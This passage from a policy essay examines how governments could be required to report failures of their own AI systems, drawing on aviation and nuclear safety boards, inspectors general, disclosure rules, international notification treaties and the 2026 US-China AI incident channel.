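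| H.R. 8800 programme (proposed) | Unclear | Yes, the Defense Department | No | Official inside the department | Unclear | Unclear |
| Senate contractor bill (proposed) | Large AI contractors | No | No | Defense Department | 72 hours or 7 days | Unclear |
| UK transparency standard | Central departments and some other bodies | Yes, but no incident reports | Yes, for national security | The public | None for failures | Uses, not failures |
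| China's cyber-incident rules | Network operators | Yes | Military networks have separate rules | Own cybersecurity office, then regulator | 2 hours, then 1 hour if major | Not required |

None of the rules in the table requires a public body to tell the public when its AI fails. Some require agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, and others require agencies to report failures but not to publish the reports.

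### Government as the recipient

Proposals for new rules mostly have the same gap, because they start from the problem that companies know more about AI than governments do. For example, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that the provider of a frontier system write a "national security case" before releasing it. This is a structured argument that the system doesn't pose a serious threat. One claim in it might be that the system can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws.

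An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If an amateur did use the system to break into a power company, the provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of finding out. The agency could help contain the damage, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant provider to improve its security.

Ortega's definition avoids some problems with the American state laws because it doesn't require 50 deaths or proof that a model meant to deceive anyone. It would also suit governments fairly well, because a ministry would have to write down its system's limits beforehand. But in Ortega's proposal, it is always the provider that reports to the government. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would exclude a model that an army built for itself.

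This is partly a reasonable choice of scope, because Ortega is concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and companies build nearly all the systems that might enable them. The proposal borrows from how the United States handles incidents in aviation, biological research and nuclear power. Its template for nuclear power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which doesn't regulate the government's own weapons reactors, although the accidents at Kyshtym and Windscale both happened at weapons sites.

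Arnold and Llerena want developers to submit more detailed reports and states to share them with the federal government, which they expect to lead on national security. They also want the federal government to have the power to share information with the public and vulnerable companies. That power would let an agency warn people about a company's model, but wouldn't require it to disclose that the same model had failed while the agency was using it.

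Many countries don't yet have working arrangements for reporting AI incidents, even for companies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It excluded military AI.

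## How could a country make its own agencies report AI failures?

A country that wanted its agencies to tell the public about their AI failures could borrow most of the rules it needs from aviation, nuclear safety and company law. A full system would have eight parts, each addressing a different reason agencies don't report failures.

| Part | Reason for silence |
| --- | --- |
| A trigger defined by facts | The agency judges whether it was at fault |
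| An independent recipient with security-cleared staff | Nobody outside the agency may see the evidence |
| A full secret report and a short public one | A detailed public account could help an adversary |
| A publication date that only a named official can postpone | An inquiry can stay open for as long as the agency likes |
| A separate report from the supplier | The agency's account is the only one |
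| Protected reporting by staff | People who notice a failure fear for their careers |
| Preserved logs | The evidence disappears before anyone asks for it |
| A penalty that works on a public body | A fine only moves public money around |

### What triggers a report?

Under the EU AI Act, a reluctant agency can decide that its system probably didn't cause the harm. Plain facts leave less room for argument. A law could require an agency to report whenever:

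- someone dies or suffers serious injury after a decision that used an AI system's output
- the agency reverses more than 100 decisions in which the same system played a part
- a test finds that the system makes significantly more errors about one group of people than another
- the system does something that isn't on a written list of permitted actions
- staff switch the system off because they think it is unsafe

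The agency doesn't have to accept that the AI was to blame in any of these cases. Under the rule about tests, Britain's welfare department would have had to report the bias in its fraud model as soon as its own analysis found it.

Under a similar rule in California, companies that test self-driving cars on public roads must report collisions regardless of who was at fault. The state also records how many miles the cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use the official collision rate to check a database built from press coverage. In that database, reports of self-driving incidents came an average of 170 days after the events.

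Agencies could still exploit the wording of a reporting rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine American industries and describes several cases of firms doing this. Some states exempted encrypted data from the duty to report data breaches, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An agency might similarly stop at 99 reversed decisions, so somebody outside it needs the power to revise the thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjustable thresholds for rules on AI companies too.

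Another objection is that a broad trigger would send the recipient too many trivial reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. An agency with ten harmful AI failures a year might then have 3,000 near misses. If each took 40 hours to investigate, the agency would need about 70 full-time staff. Filling in a half-hour form for each would take 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year. Near misses should therefore get the short form, with a full investigation only when the forms show a pattern.

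### Two investigations of one accident

People who might lose their jobs over a mistake have good reason not to describe it candidly. Wei and Heim found few reporting systems meant both for learning from accidents and for holding someone responsible, because the two aims usually need opposite designs.

The American armed forces get around this by investigating a serious aircraft accident twice. In the Air Force, a safety board normally investigates first. It can promise witnesses that their statements will stay confidential and that commanders won't use them to discipline anyone. The board's analysis stays inside the military, where other crews can learn from it.

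A second board then writes a report for the public. It gets the flight data and other factual evidence from the safety board but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again. Federal law requires most of its members to come from outside the unit that had the accident. Courts can't use the board's opinion about the cause as evidence, so it is freer to give one.

The public reports contain enough detail for people to challenge them. After a CV-22 aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2010, the head of the accident board concluded that a loss of engine power had contributed. A more senior general disagreed, and the Air Force published both opinions. After an F-22 fighter crashed in Alaska the same year, the accident board blamed the pilot, whose oxygen supply had failed. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the facts in the board's report didn't support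 this conclusion, but the Air Force stood by it.

The main weakness is that one service appoints both boards. The head of the CV-22 board later said he had been under heavy pressure to change his report. The definition of an accident is also too narrow for AI. A missile that hits the building it was aimed at has generally worked as intended, even if the building turns out to be a school, so an AI version would need to count strikes on the wrong target as accidents.

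With that change, the arrangement would suit AI well. An analyst could admit to the safety board that she had stopped checking a tool's recommendations, while the public board would have to establish that from the logs.

### A watchdog for nuclear weapons plants

Someone outside the agency has to read the secret report. In the earlier model, a confidential recipient made disclosure more attractive. The recipient shouldn't also be responsible for promoting the technology. The ministry that oversaw Japan's nuclear regulator also promoted nuclear power, and it passed a whistleblower's name to TEPCO.

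The closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. During the Cold War the government shielded those sites from independent oversight. According to Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), revelations of reckless operations and pressure from workers and other citizens led to reforms, including the board's creation in 1988.

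The board can't fine anyone or close a plant, and under the U.S. Code its reviews of a new building can't delay construction. Its power comes from making the energy secretary answer in public. The steps are in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023):

1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final version.
3. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 with the board's agreement, to accept or reject it in writing, and must publish the answer.
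4. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress.

The published versions leave out classified information. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president makes the decision.

The procedure has had results. In 2009 the board warned publicly that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos laboratory's plutonium building could expose people outside to more than a hundred times the department's guideline dose of radiation. The department accepted the board's recommendation and strengthened the building. In 2019 the board made a recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. The department rejected it, and the board then required yearly progress reports.

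The department also issued an order in 2018 to limit what the board could see. Congress responded the next year by changing the board's legal right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". The same amendment barred the board from publishing legally protected information, including the department's internal deliberations.

The board's current trouble began with vacancies. It should have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It lost its quorum in January 2025 and has had only one member since October 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. The White House did not cut the board's budget, and requested an increase from $42 million to $45 million for 2027.

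In a letter of 29 April 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) objected to an Energy Department memo's claim that the energy secretary could refuse the board access by deciding that a matter was outside its jurisdiction. Some officials had also cited the board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not replying to its requests. The board answered that the law lets it decide what information it needs.

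In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) lists eight explicit refusals in six months and calls its access problems the most significant in its history. The board couldn't complete a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where stray electricity could reach a nuclear explosive. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the information refused included schedules of highly hazardous activities at the Nevada site.

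The department's argument has some merit, because the Nevada site also does work that the board doesn't oversee. But if the department decides which lines to remove, the board can't check whether it removed the right ones.

The public also lost information when the board stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports in 2026 while it worked with the department to review them for sensitive content, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some findings still became public. By October, the trade press was citing a September staff report on two near misses at an underground waste site (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says*, 2026).

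An AI equivalent should therefore let members stay until their successors arrive, and let its permanent staff receive and publish reports even when seats are empty.

### Inspectors general and intelligence committees

American inspectors general report to Congress as well as to their agencies. They can read secret files, and some have been very critical. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods on prisoners. The public got a readable, though still censored, copy of the report in 2009, after a lawsuit.

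To protect national security, the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain why. This is a sensible safeguard because it makes somebody take responsibility for stopping the investigation.

Inspectors general are easy to remove, though. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

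Intelligence committees are harder for a president or prime minister to dismiss, but they depend on the government for access and often for permission to publish. The US Senate's committee wrote a secret report of about 6,700 pages on the CIA's interrogations and published a 525-page summary in 2014, which shows that a committee can inform the public while keeping its full report secret. The CIA's inspector general confirmed that CIA staff improperly accessed computer files the committee was using during the inquiry.

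In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister, Boris Johnson, its report on Russia in October 2019. He didn't clear it until after the December election. The committee then had no members until July 2020, when new members were appointed and published the report.

An independent office would be the better main recipient for AI reports because it can employ engineers and keep working through elections. The committee should still get a copy of every full report, in case the government leaves the office without members or money.

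### When does the public find out?

The public needs much less information than the independent office. Within 14 days, the agency could publish a notice of what happened, who was harmed, which agency was responsible and whether it had used AI. By day 60, it could publish a one-page report on the cause and the repair. The office would read the full version and decide whether the agency had left out anything it could safely publish.

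Even one page might help an adversary if it described a weakness that the agency hadn't fixed, so the system needs a way to delay publication for a limited time.

One possible model is the US rule on disclosing cyberattacks against companies. Since December 2023, most companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Only the attorney general can delay disclosure on security grounds, by writing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The first delay can last up to 30 days, the second another 30, and a third, for extraordinary national security risks, another 60. AT&T got two delays in 2024 for a theft of customers' call records, which it announced 84 days after hearing of it.

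Governments can delay disclosure for years if the law doesn't limit delays. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all government records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, unless the president certified that identifiable harm would outweigh the public interest. The law gave this decision to a named official but didn't limit the number of postponements. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the exception, and thousands of records stayed partly secret until 2025.

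A British case shows why the limit matters even when the danger is real. In August 2023 the Ministry of Defence discovered that an official had accidentally leaked the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. For almost two years, a court banned reporting of the leak, and of the ban itself, because the Taliban might use the list to find people. The government didn't tell the Intelligence and Security Committee about the leak. A review in 2025 found it unlikely that the leak had greatly increased the danger.

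The responsible minister could postpone the one-page report on an AI failure twice, by 30 days each time, but would have to give the office and the committee a written reason. The public would see the minister's name and the new date. If the agency still hadn't published by day 120, the office would publish its own version.

### Suppliers, staff and logs

An agency will find it harder to leave things out of a report if someone else reports the same failure. Aviation shows the value of several reporters. In research Wei and Heim describe on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other people had already submitted.

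An AI supplier should report failures to the independent office as well as to the agency that bought the system, as a Senate bill on Pentagon contractors proposes. Even if the system runs on a classified network, the supplier can say which faults it had warned about. Its main reason to keep quiet is the risk of losing the next contract, so the law would have to protect suppliers that report and deny future government work to those that hide a known fault.

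Staff need a reporting channel that their managers don't control. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined NASA's similar system for railways by 2022, so confidentiality alone isn't enough. An AI law would have to give staff the right to report even if their agency didn't want to take part.

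Secret work can still be investigated. The nuclear safety board investigated the Pantex weapons plant after workers raised concerns about parts that keep nuclear explosives safe, and it identified 19 possible improvements.

Two sources that are each unlikely to expose a hidden failure can together make exposure more likely than not. Suppose an agency hides a failure, and there is a 40% chance that the supplier's report exposes it and an independent 30% chance that a member of staff does. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 58%, just above the earlier model's threshold of 56%. These figures are invented, and the two chances wouldn't be fully independent in practice.

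Both accounts are more useful if someone can check them against the logs. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision but left out the dragging, which was visible on the car's full video. Once the agency files its first report, it should automatically be barred from deleting any logs, and it should send the office a copy of them within a day.

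An agency could also avoid creating logs. According to Wei and Heim, firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear the records will be used in a lawsuit. The law should therefore require agencies to record at least the system's version, its input, its recommendation and who approved the decision.

### What penalty works on an agency?

A fine is a weak threat to a public body. In 2023 Britain's data protection regulator fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 for an earlier leak about Afghans. The fine was embarrassing, but the money went from one part of the government to another, and no official had to pay any of it.

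Losing the use of an AI tool would be a stronger penalty for an agency. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the omission, and an independent office could likewise suspend an agency's permission to use a tool until the agency files its overdue report. A minister might need the power to keep a tool running during a war, but should have to sign that decision too.

Congress can also withhold money from the people responsible, and senior officials notice cuts even to a small budget like travel. In December 2025 it held back a quarter of the travel budget for the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over several items, including unedited video of its strikes on boats that it said carried drugs.

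The most useful penalty for people seeking compensation would be a legal presumption. If an agency deleted its logs or refused to show them to a judge, the court would assume that the AI system contributed to the harm. The trial judge in the Reynolds case did something similar, but the Supreme Court overturned the award, so Congress would need to write the presumption into law.

Agencies may object to these requirements because they would slow the adoption of some useful AI, especially at agencies that can't yet say what their systems do. But California has required collision reports from self-driving car companies since 2014 and still became a centre of the industry. An agency that can't keep a log and fill in a half-hour form probably isn't ready to let an AI system influence decisions about welfare benefits or bombing targets.

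### A worked example

Suppose a defence agency uses an AI tool that ranks possible targets. The tool labels a grain store as an ammunition depot, an officer approves a strike, and 12 workers die. The agency must report the incident because people died after a decision that used the tool's output, whatever the cause turns out to be.

| Day | Step | Independent office sees | Intelligence committee sees | Public sees |
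| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agency freezes the logs | A copy of the logs | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| 3 | Agency's first report | Place, time, software version, known deaths | That a case exists | Nothing yet |
| 10 | Supplier's report | A fault in a recent update, and the date of a warning to the agency | Nothing new | Nothing yet |
| 14 | Public notice | The notice | The notice | The agency's strike killed 12 civilians, and it had used AI |
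| 30 | Agency's full secret report | The full report | The full report | Nothing new |
| 60 | Minister postpones the public report | The written reason | The written reason | The minister's name and the new date |
| 90 | Public report | The public report and proof of the repair | The office's assessment of the case | One page on the cause and the repair |

The agency's secret report correctly says that an analyst relied on a four-year-old satellite image. The supplier reports that an update had stopped the tool from showing image dates, and that the company had warned the agency 16 days before the strike. The office checks the logs, finds that an officer opened the warning, and asks the agency why it left the warning out of its report.

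Meanwhile, an analyst tells the confidential safety inquiry that her team received about 40 software notices a day and had stopped reading them. The inquiry shares this lesson with other units that use the tool, without naming her. Her commander can't punish her for the statement, but the public inquiry can still use the log to show that the agency had received the warning.

On day 60 the minister has a good reason to delay disclosure. Some copies of the tool still hide the dates of images, and an enemy who knew this could move weapons into buildings that looked harmless in old images. Engineers finish the repair on day 75. The public report appears on day 90 and says that the tool presented an old image as current, that the agency had received a warning, and that it has repaired every copy. It doesn't name the satellite, the other targets or the officer.

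If the officer had noticed the mistake and cancelled the strike, the agency would have filed the short form for near misses. The supplier would still have had to report its faulty update. The public would have seen only one more near miss in a yearly total, but the office could have warned other users before anyone died.

### What if the government repeals or ignores the rule?

A government can cancel its own instructions much more easily than an act of parliament, as the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. The Department of Energy can change the rules for its own sites with similar ease. In August 2025 it gave its nuclear energy office separate reporting rules, *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025).

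A year later, under an initiative called Project Velocity, the department revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. A letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) complains that the changes end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries, and asks the department's inspector general to investigate. The contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, shows that the department's general order on reporting such events was removed on 18 August.

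Supporters see this as cutting paperwork. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) says the department is applying its requirements "in a smarter, more effective way" and remains committed to safety management. That may be true of many directives, but if each laboratory starts to record accidents differently, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether safety has improved.

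The reporting triggers, deadlines and logging rules for AI should be in a statute, because a government can repeal a statute only with a public vote in the legislature. Outsiders should also be able to sue over a missed deadline, as they can under freedom of information law, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the government's goodwill.

Ignoring a statute is easier than repealing it, as the nuclear safety board's experience shows. One remedy is to require each agency to file a signed statement every six months, even when it has no AI failures to report. An agency that filed nothing would then be visibly breaking the law, and an official who hid a failure would have to sign a false statement. The nuclear safety board already has to tell Congress twice a year about any refusal of access. DNFSB (2025) reported none in July 2025, so Congress could tell that the eight refusals a year later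 were a change.

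## Could governments be bound to tell each other about AI failures?

A domestic reporting law does little for people in other countries. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). It did not intercept the ship, and the public found out only when CNN reported the story on 18 September. There is no public sign that Washington had told Beijing.

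Most countries have already accepted a legal duty to warn others about nuclear accidents and epidemics. These duties mostly cover dangers that could cross a border, and the country where the danger arises usually decides whether it qualifies.

### The nuclear accident convention

Five months after Chernobyl, the members of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear body, adopted a treaty on warning each other about nuclear accidents. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a country has to report an accident when:

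- it involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to
- the release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for another country's radiation safety

The country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own radiation measurements. The treaty sets no deadline in hours, but every member must keep a contact point open around the clock.

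The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so military reactors count. Nuclear weapons aren't on it, but under Article 3 countries "may" report other accidents, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report accidents involving weapons.

A week after the treaty's adoption, an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. Gorbachev informed President Reagan the next day, and Tass announced the accident. The Soviet Union had said nothing in 1968 when it lost the submarine that the *Glomar Explorer* later tried to raise. The new promise may have helped, but American aircraft were soon photographing K-219, so silence would have achieved little.

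The border condition leaves a large gap in what governments must report. Nearly all the fallout from Kyshtym landed inside the Soviet Union, so the treaty probably wouldn't require a government to report the same accident today.

Countries can also disagree about what matters to a neighbour. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident. But in April 2011, when TEPCO released about 11,500 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific, South Korea complained that nobody had warned it beforehand. Japan held that the water posed no significant danger to other countries.

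Russia could make a similar argument about the ruthenium cloud of 2017, because the levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless. After the Nyonoksa explosion, whether the treaty applied depended partly on how the device was described. Rosatom said it had a radioactive power source, and the treaty covers such sources in medicine, industry, research and spacecraft, but not in missiles. The treaty would have covered a small reactor, though Russia could still have said that the release was too small to matter abroad.

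A country that thinks another has broken the treaty can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice. However, members can opt out of both when they join, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all did.

### Preventing war by mistake

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for the Chinese ship. Each country promised to warn the other about events that could start a nuclear war by accident. The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists the dangers as technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorised action, all of which could apply to AI.

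Each side must notify the other immediately if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. In both cases, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other. Urgent messages go over the hotline between the two capitals. Neither government has to tell its public anything, and the agreement has no inspectors or court.

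On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and dismissed the warning within minutes, but the story reached the press. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, apparently learned about the false alarm from the news, and on 14 November he complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors.

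The agreement's drafters had thought about warning systems, but the United States could have argued that a training exercise on a screen isn't an "unidentified object". A duty to report AI failures could have the same problem if it listed particular kinds of malfunction. A safer trigger would be the result of the failure, such as forces preparing to act against another country because of false information.

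Since 1988 the two countries have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine arms control notices and can send urgent messages. Staff contact each other every two hours to test the line, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). This regular use means that someone will be there to answer an urgent message. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have proved their worth, though they admit that the effect on the risk of war is hard to measure.

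### The 24-hour rule for epidemics

The International Health Regulations, which countries rewrote in 2005 after SARS, have a firmer deadline. Global Health Rights quotes their requirement that a state notify WHO "within 24 hours of assessment" of any event that may become an international emergency. The 24 hours begin when officials assess the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak has longer to report it.

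Articles 9 and 10 of the *International Health Regulations* (2005) also let WHO act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, without waiting for the government, and ask the state to verify them. The state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If it won't cooperate, WHO can share the information it has with other countries when the danger justifies it.

Covid-19 tested these powers. On 31 December 2019 WHO found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. ProMED, a network that circulates outbreak reports, had sent an alert the night before. WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. By then government laboratories in China had the virus's genetic sequence, which other countries needed to develop tests. Nobody published a sequence until 11 January, when a team in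 Shanghai did so without official permission.

WHO publicly praised China's openness that month. In private, its officials complained that China was giving them information only minutes before it appeared on state television, according to recordings that the Associated Press later obtained. WHO was reluctant to criticise China because it relied on China's goodwill for any information that wasn't already public. Outside reports were enough to start the process, but they couldn't replace data that only the state had.

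The regulations had also worked poorly in the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. According to the encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews blamed inadequate compliance for much of the slow response and agreed that countries' assessments of their own readiness were unreliable. These assessments matter because a government must be able to detect an outbreak to report it within 24 hours.

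The table compares these agreements with the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

| Agreement | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Can outside reports start the process? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could matter across a border | IAEA and affected countries | "Forthwith" | No |
| US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | A nuclear incident or warning that could lead to war | The other government | Immediately | No, but either side may ask questions |
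| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An event that may become an international emergency | WHO | 24 hours after assessment | Yes |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Not stated | The other government | Not stated | Not stated |

### The US-China channel

On 20 September in New York, American officials proposed to their Chinese counterparts a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. CNN had published its story about the ship two days earlier, but there is no evidence that it prompted the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington later that week.

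The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version, which uses "AI incidents" but is otherwise almost the same. Both texts also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

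The difference in names is probably cosmetic, but an official might later use it to avoid reporting a failure, by arguing that an old target-ranking program isn't a superintelligence.

The texts' omissions are more important. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

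Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving "its" models. It is unclear whether he meant models from a country's companies, models its armed forces use, or both. The analyst's report on the Chinese ship might not count under any of these readings, because the model may have worked as such models usually do, and the danger was that people nearly acted on what it wrote.

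Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A promise to involve humans doesn't oblige anyone to report a failure. Humans approved the Minab strike, and a human analyst produced the report on the ship.

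A separate agreement may prove more useful for military failures. In September, China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details of the memorandum either.

### Should the channel be binding?

Most of the people who have thought hardest about this channel don't want it to be binding. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that it has no means of enforcement or verification. She suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so reduces the risk of accidental escalation.

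In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks to agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model the talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

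The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. They have lasted for more than 25 years, but China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. A dialogue that stops when relations are bad may be unavailable when people need it most.

Elmgren's other proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written with Clarissa Koh, tries to deal with this problem. It provisionally recommends a dedicated line run by civilian agencies, because military contacts are usually among the first to suffer in a political dispute. It suggests the State Department and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, for the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for the Chinese side. Both sides would also use the line for routine messages, as the nuclear centres do.

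The existing hotlines have a poor record. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. A call on the separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

Their channel would be voluntary and would cover malfunctions, misuse by criminals or terrorists, stolen models and unintended effects across borders. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property, requiring an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would keep out trivial reports, but it would also exclude most government AI failures, including Robodebt, and probably the false report about the ship, since nobody needed rescuing. Godek and Elmgren's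 plan might cover more of these cases because it includes military subgroups and a review after each incident.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, ask for even less. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing and controlling models, without negotiating commitments or even shared norms. One reason is that talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly when the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. They think formal limits should wait until the two sides trust each other more.

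The main argument for a voluntary channel is that governments might accept it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States also left the WHO in January 2026, so it is unlikely to welcome a similar body for AI soon. The argument against is that a voluntary rule is weakest when the failure is embarrassing. A government that willingly reports the theft of a company's model by criminals may hesitate to report that its own analysts nearly started a fight over a machine's mistake.

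Both sides might accept a narrow duty. Each government could promise to warn the other within 24 hours if one of its AI systems, or its reliance on one, led or nearly led to unauthorised action against the other's territory, forces or networks. A binding promise would give officials who wanted to send a warning something to cite when colleagues objected, though it wouldn't guarantee compliance, as the nuclear treaty shows.

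### Why tell a rival and not the public?

A government may have good reason to warn a rival about an AI failure while hiding it from its own citizens. Suppose an American military AI agent accidentally enters the network that runs a Chinese port. China might mistake this for an attack and retaliate.

Using the earlier model's scale, suppose retaliation would cost the United States 200, and a warning cuts the chance of it from 10% to 2%. The warning is then worth 16. Telling China costs 5 in lost security, plus perhaps 1 in blame if China keeps the matter quiet, so the United States comes out 10 ahead. Telling the American public as well would add another 9 in blame and do nothing more to calm China. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

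Governments sometimes tell foreigners before they tell their own public, as Japanese officials did with their fallout predictions during the Fukushima accident. The 1986 treaty lets a country supply information in confidence.

A private warning is good for controlling a crisis because the recipient mainly needs to know whether an attack is under way and whether it will stop. "A software fault caused this, and we have shut the system down" may be enough. That message leaves out who ignored a warning or skipped a test, and a rival has little reason to ask on behalf of American voters or victims. Elmgren and Koh deliberately keep attribution out of their channel. This is a sensible way to avoid arguments during an emergency, but it does nothing for accountability.

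A secret shared with a rival is also hard to keep. China could publish the warning whenever that suited it, and the American government would then have to explain why it had told China before telling Congress. That risk might lead the government to tell the public itself. But China might prefer to keep the secret, either to use it as leverage or because it wanted the United States to be equally discreet about China's own failures.

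A country can fix part of this with a domestic law that requires the government to copy every alert to the legislature's intelligence committee and the independent office on the same day, and to publish a yearly count of alerts. The rival would still get its quick warning, and people with the power to investigate would also know about the failure.

### What could replace radiation monitors?

Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident without Soviet cooperation because radioactive fallout drifted across its border. AI failures rarely leave evidence that other countries can detect from abroad, so governments would need other ways to check what their rivals tell them.

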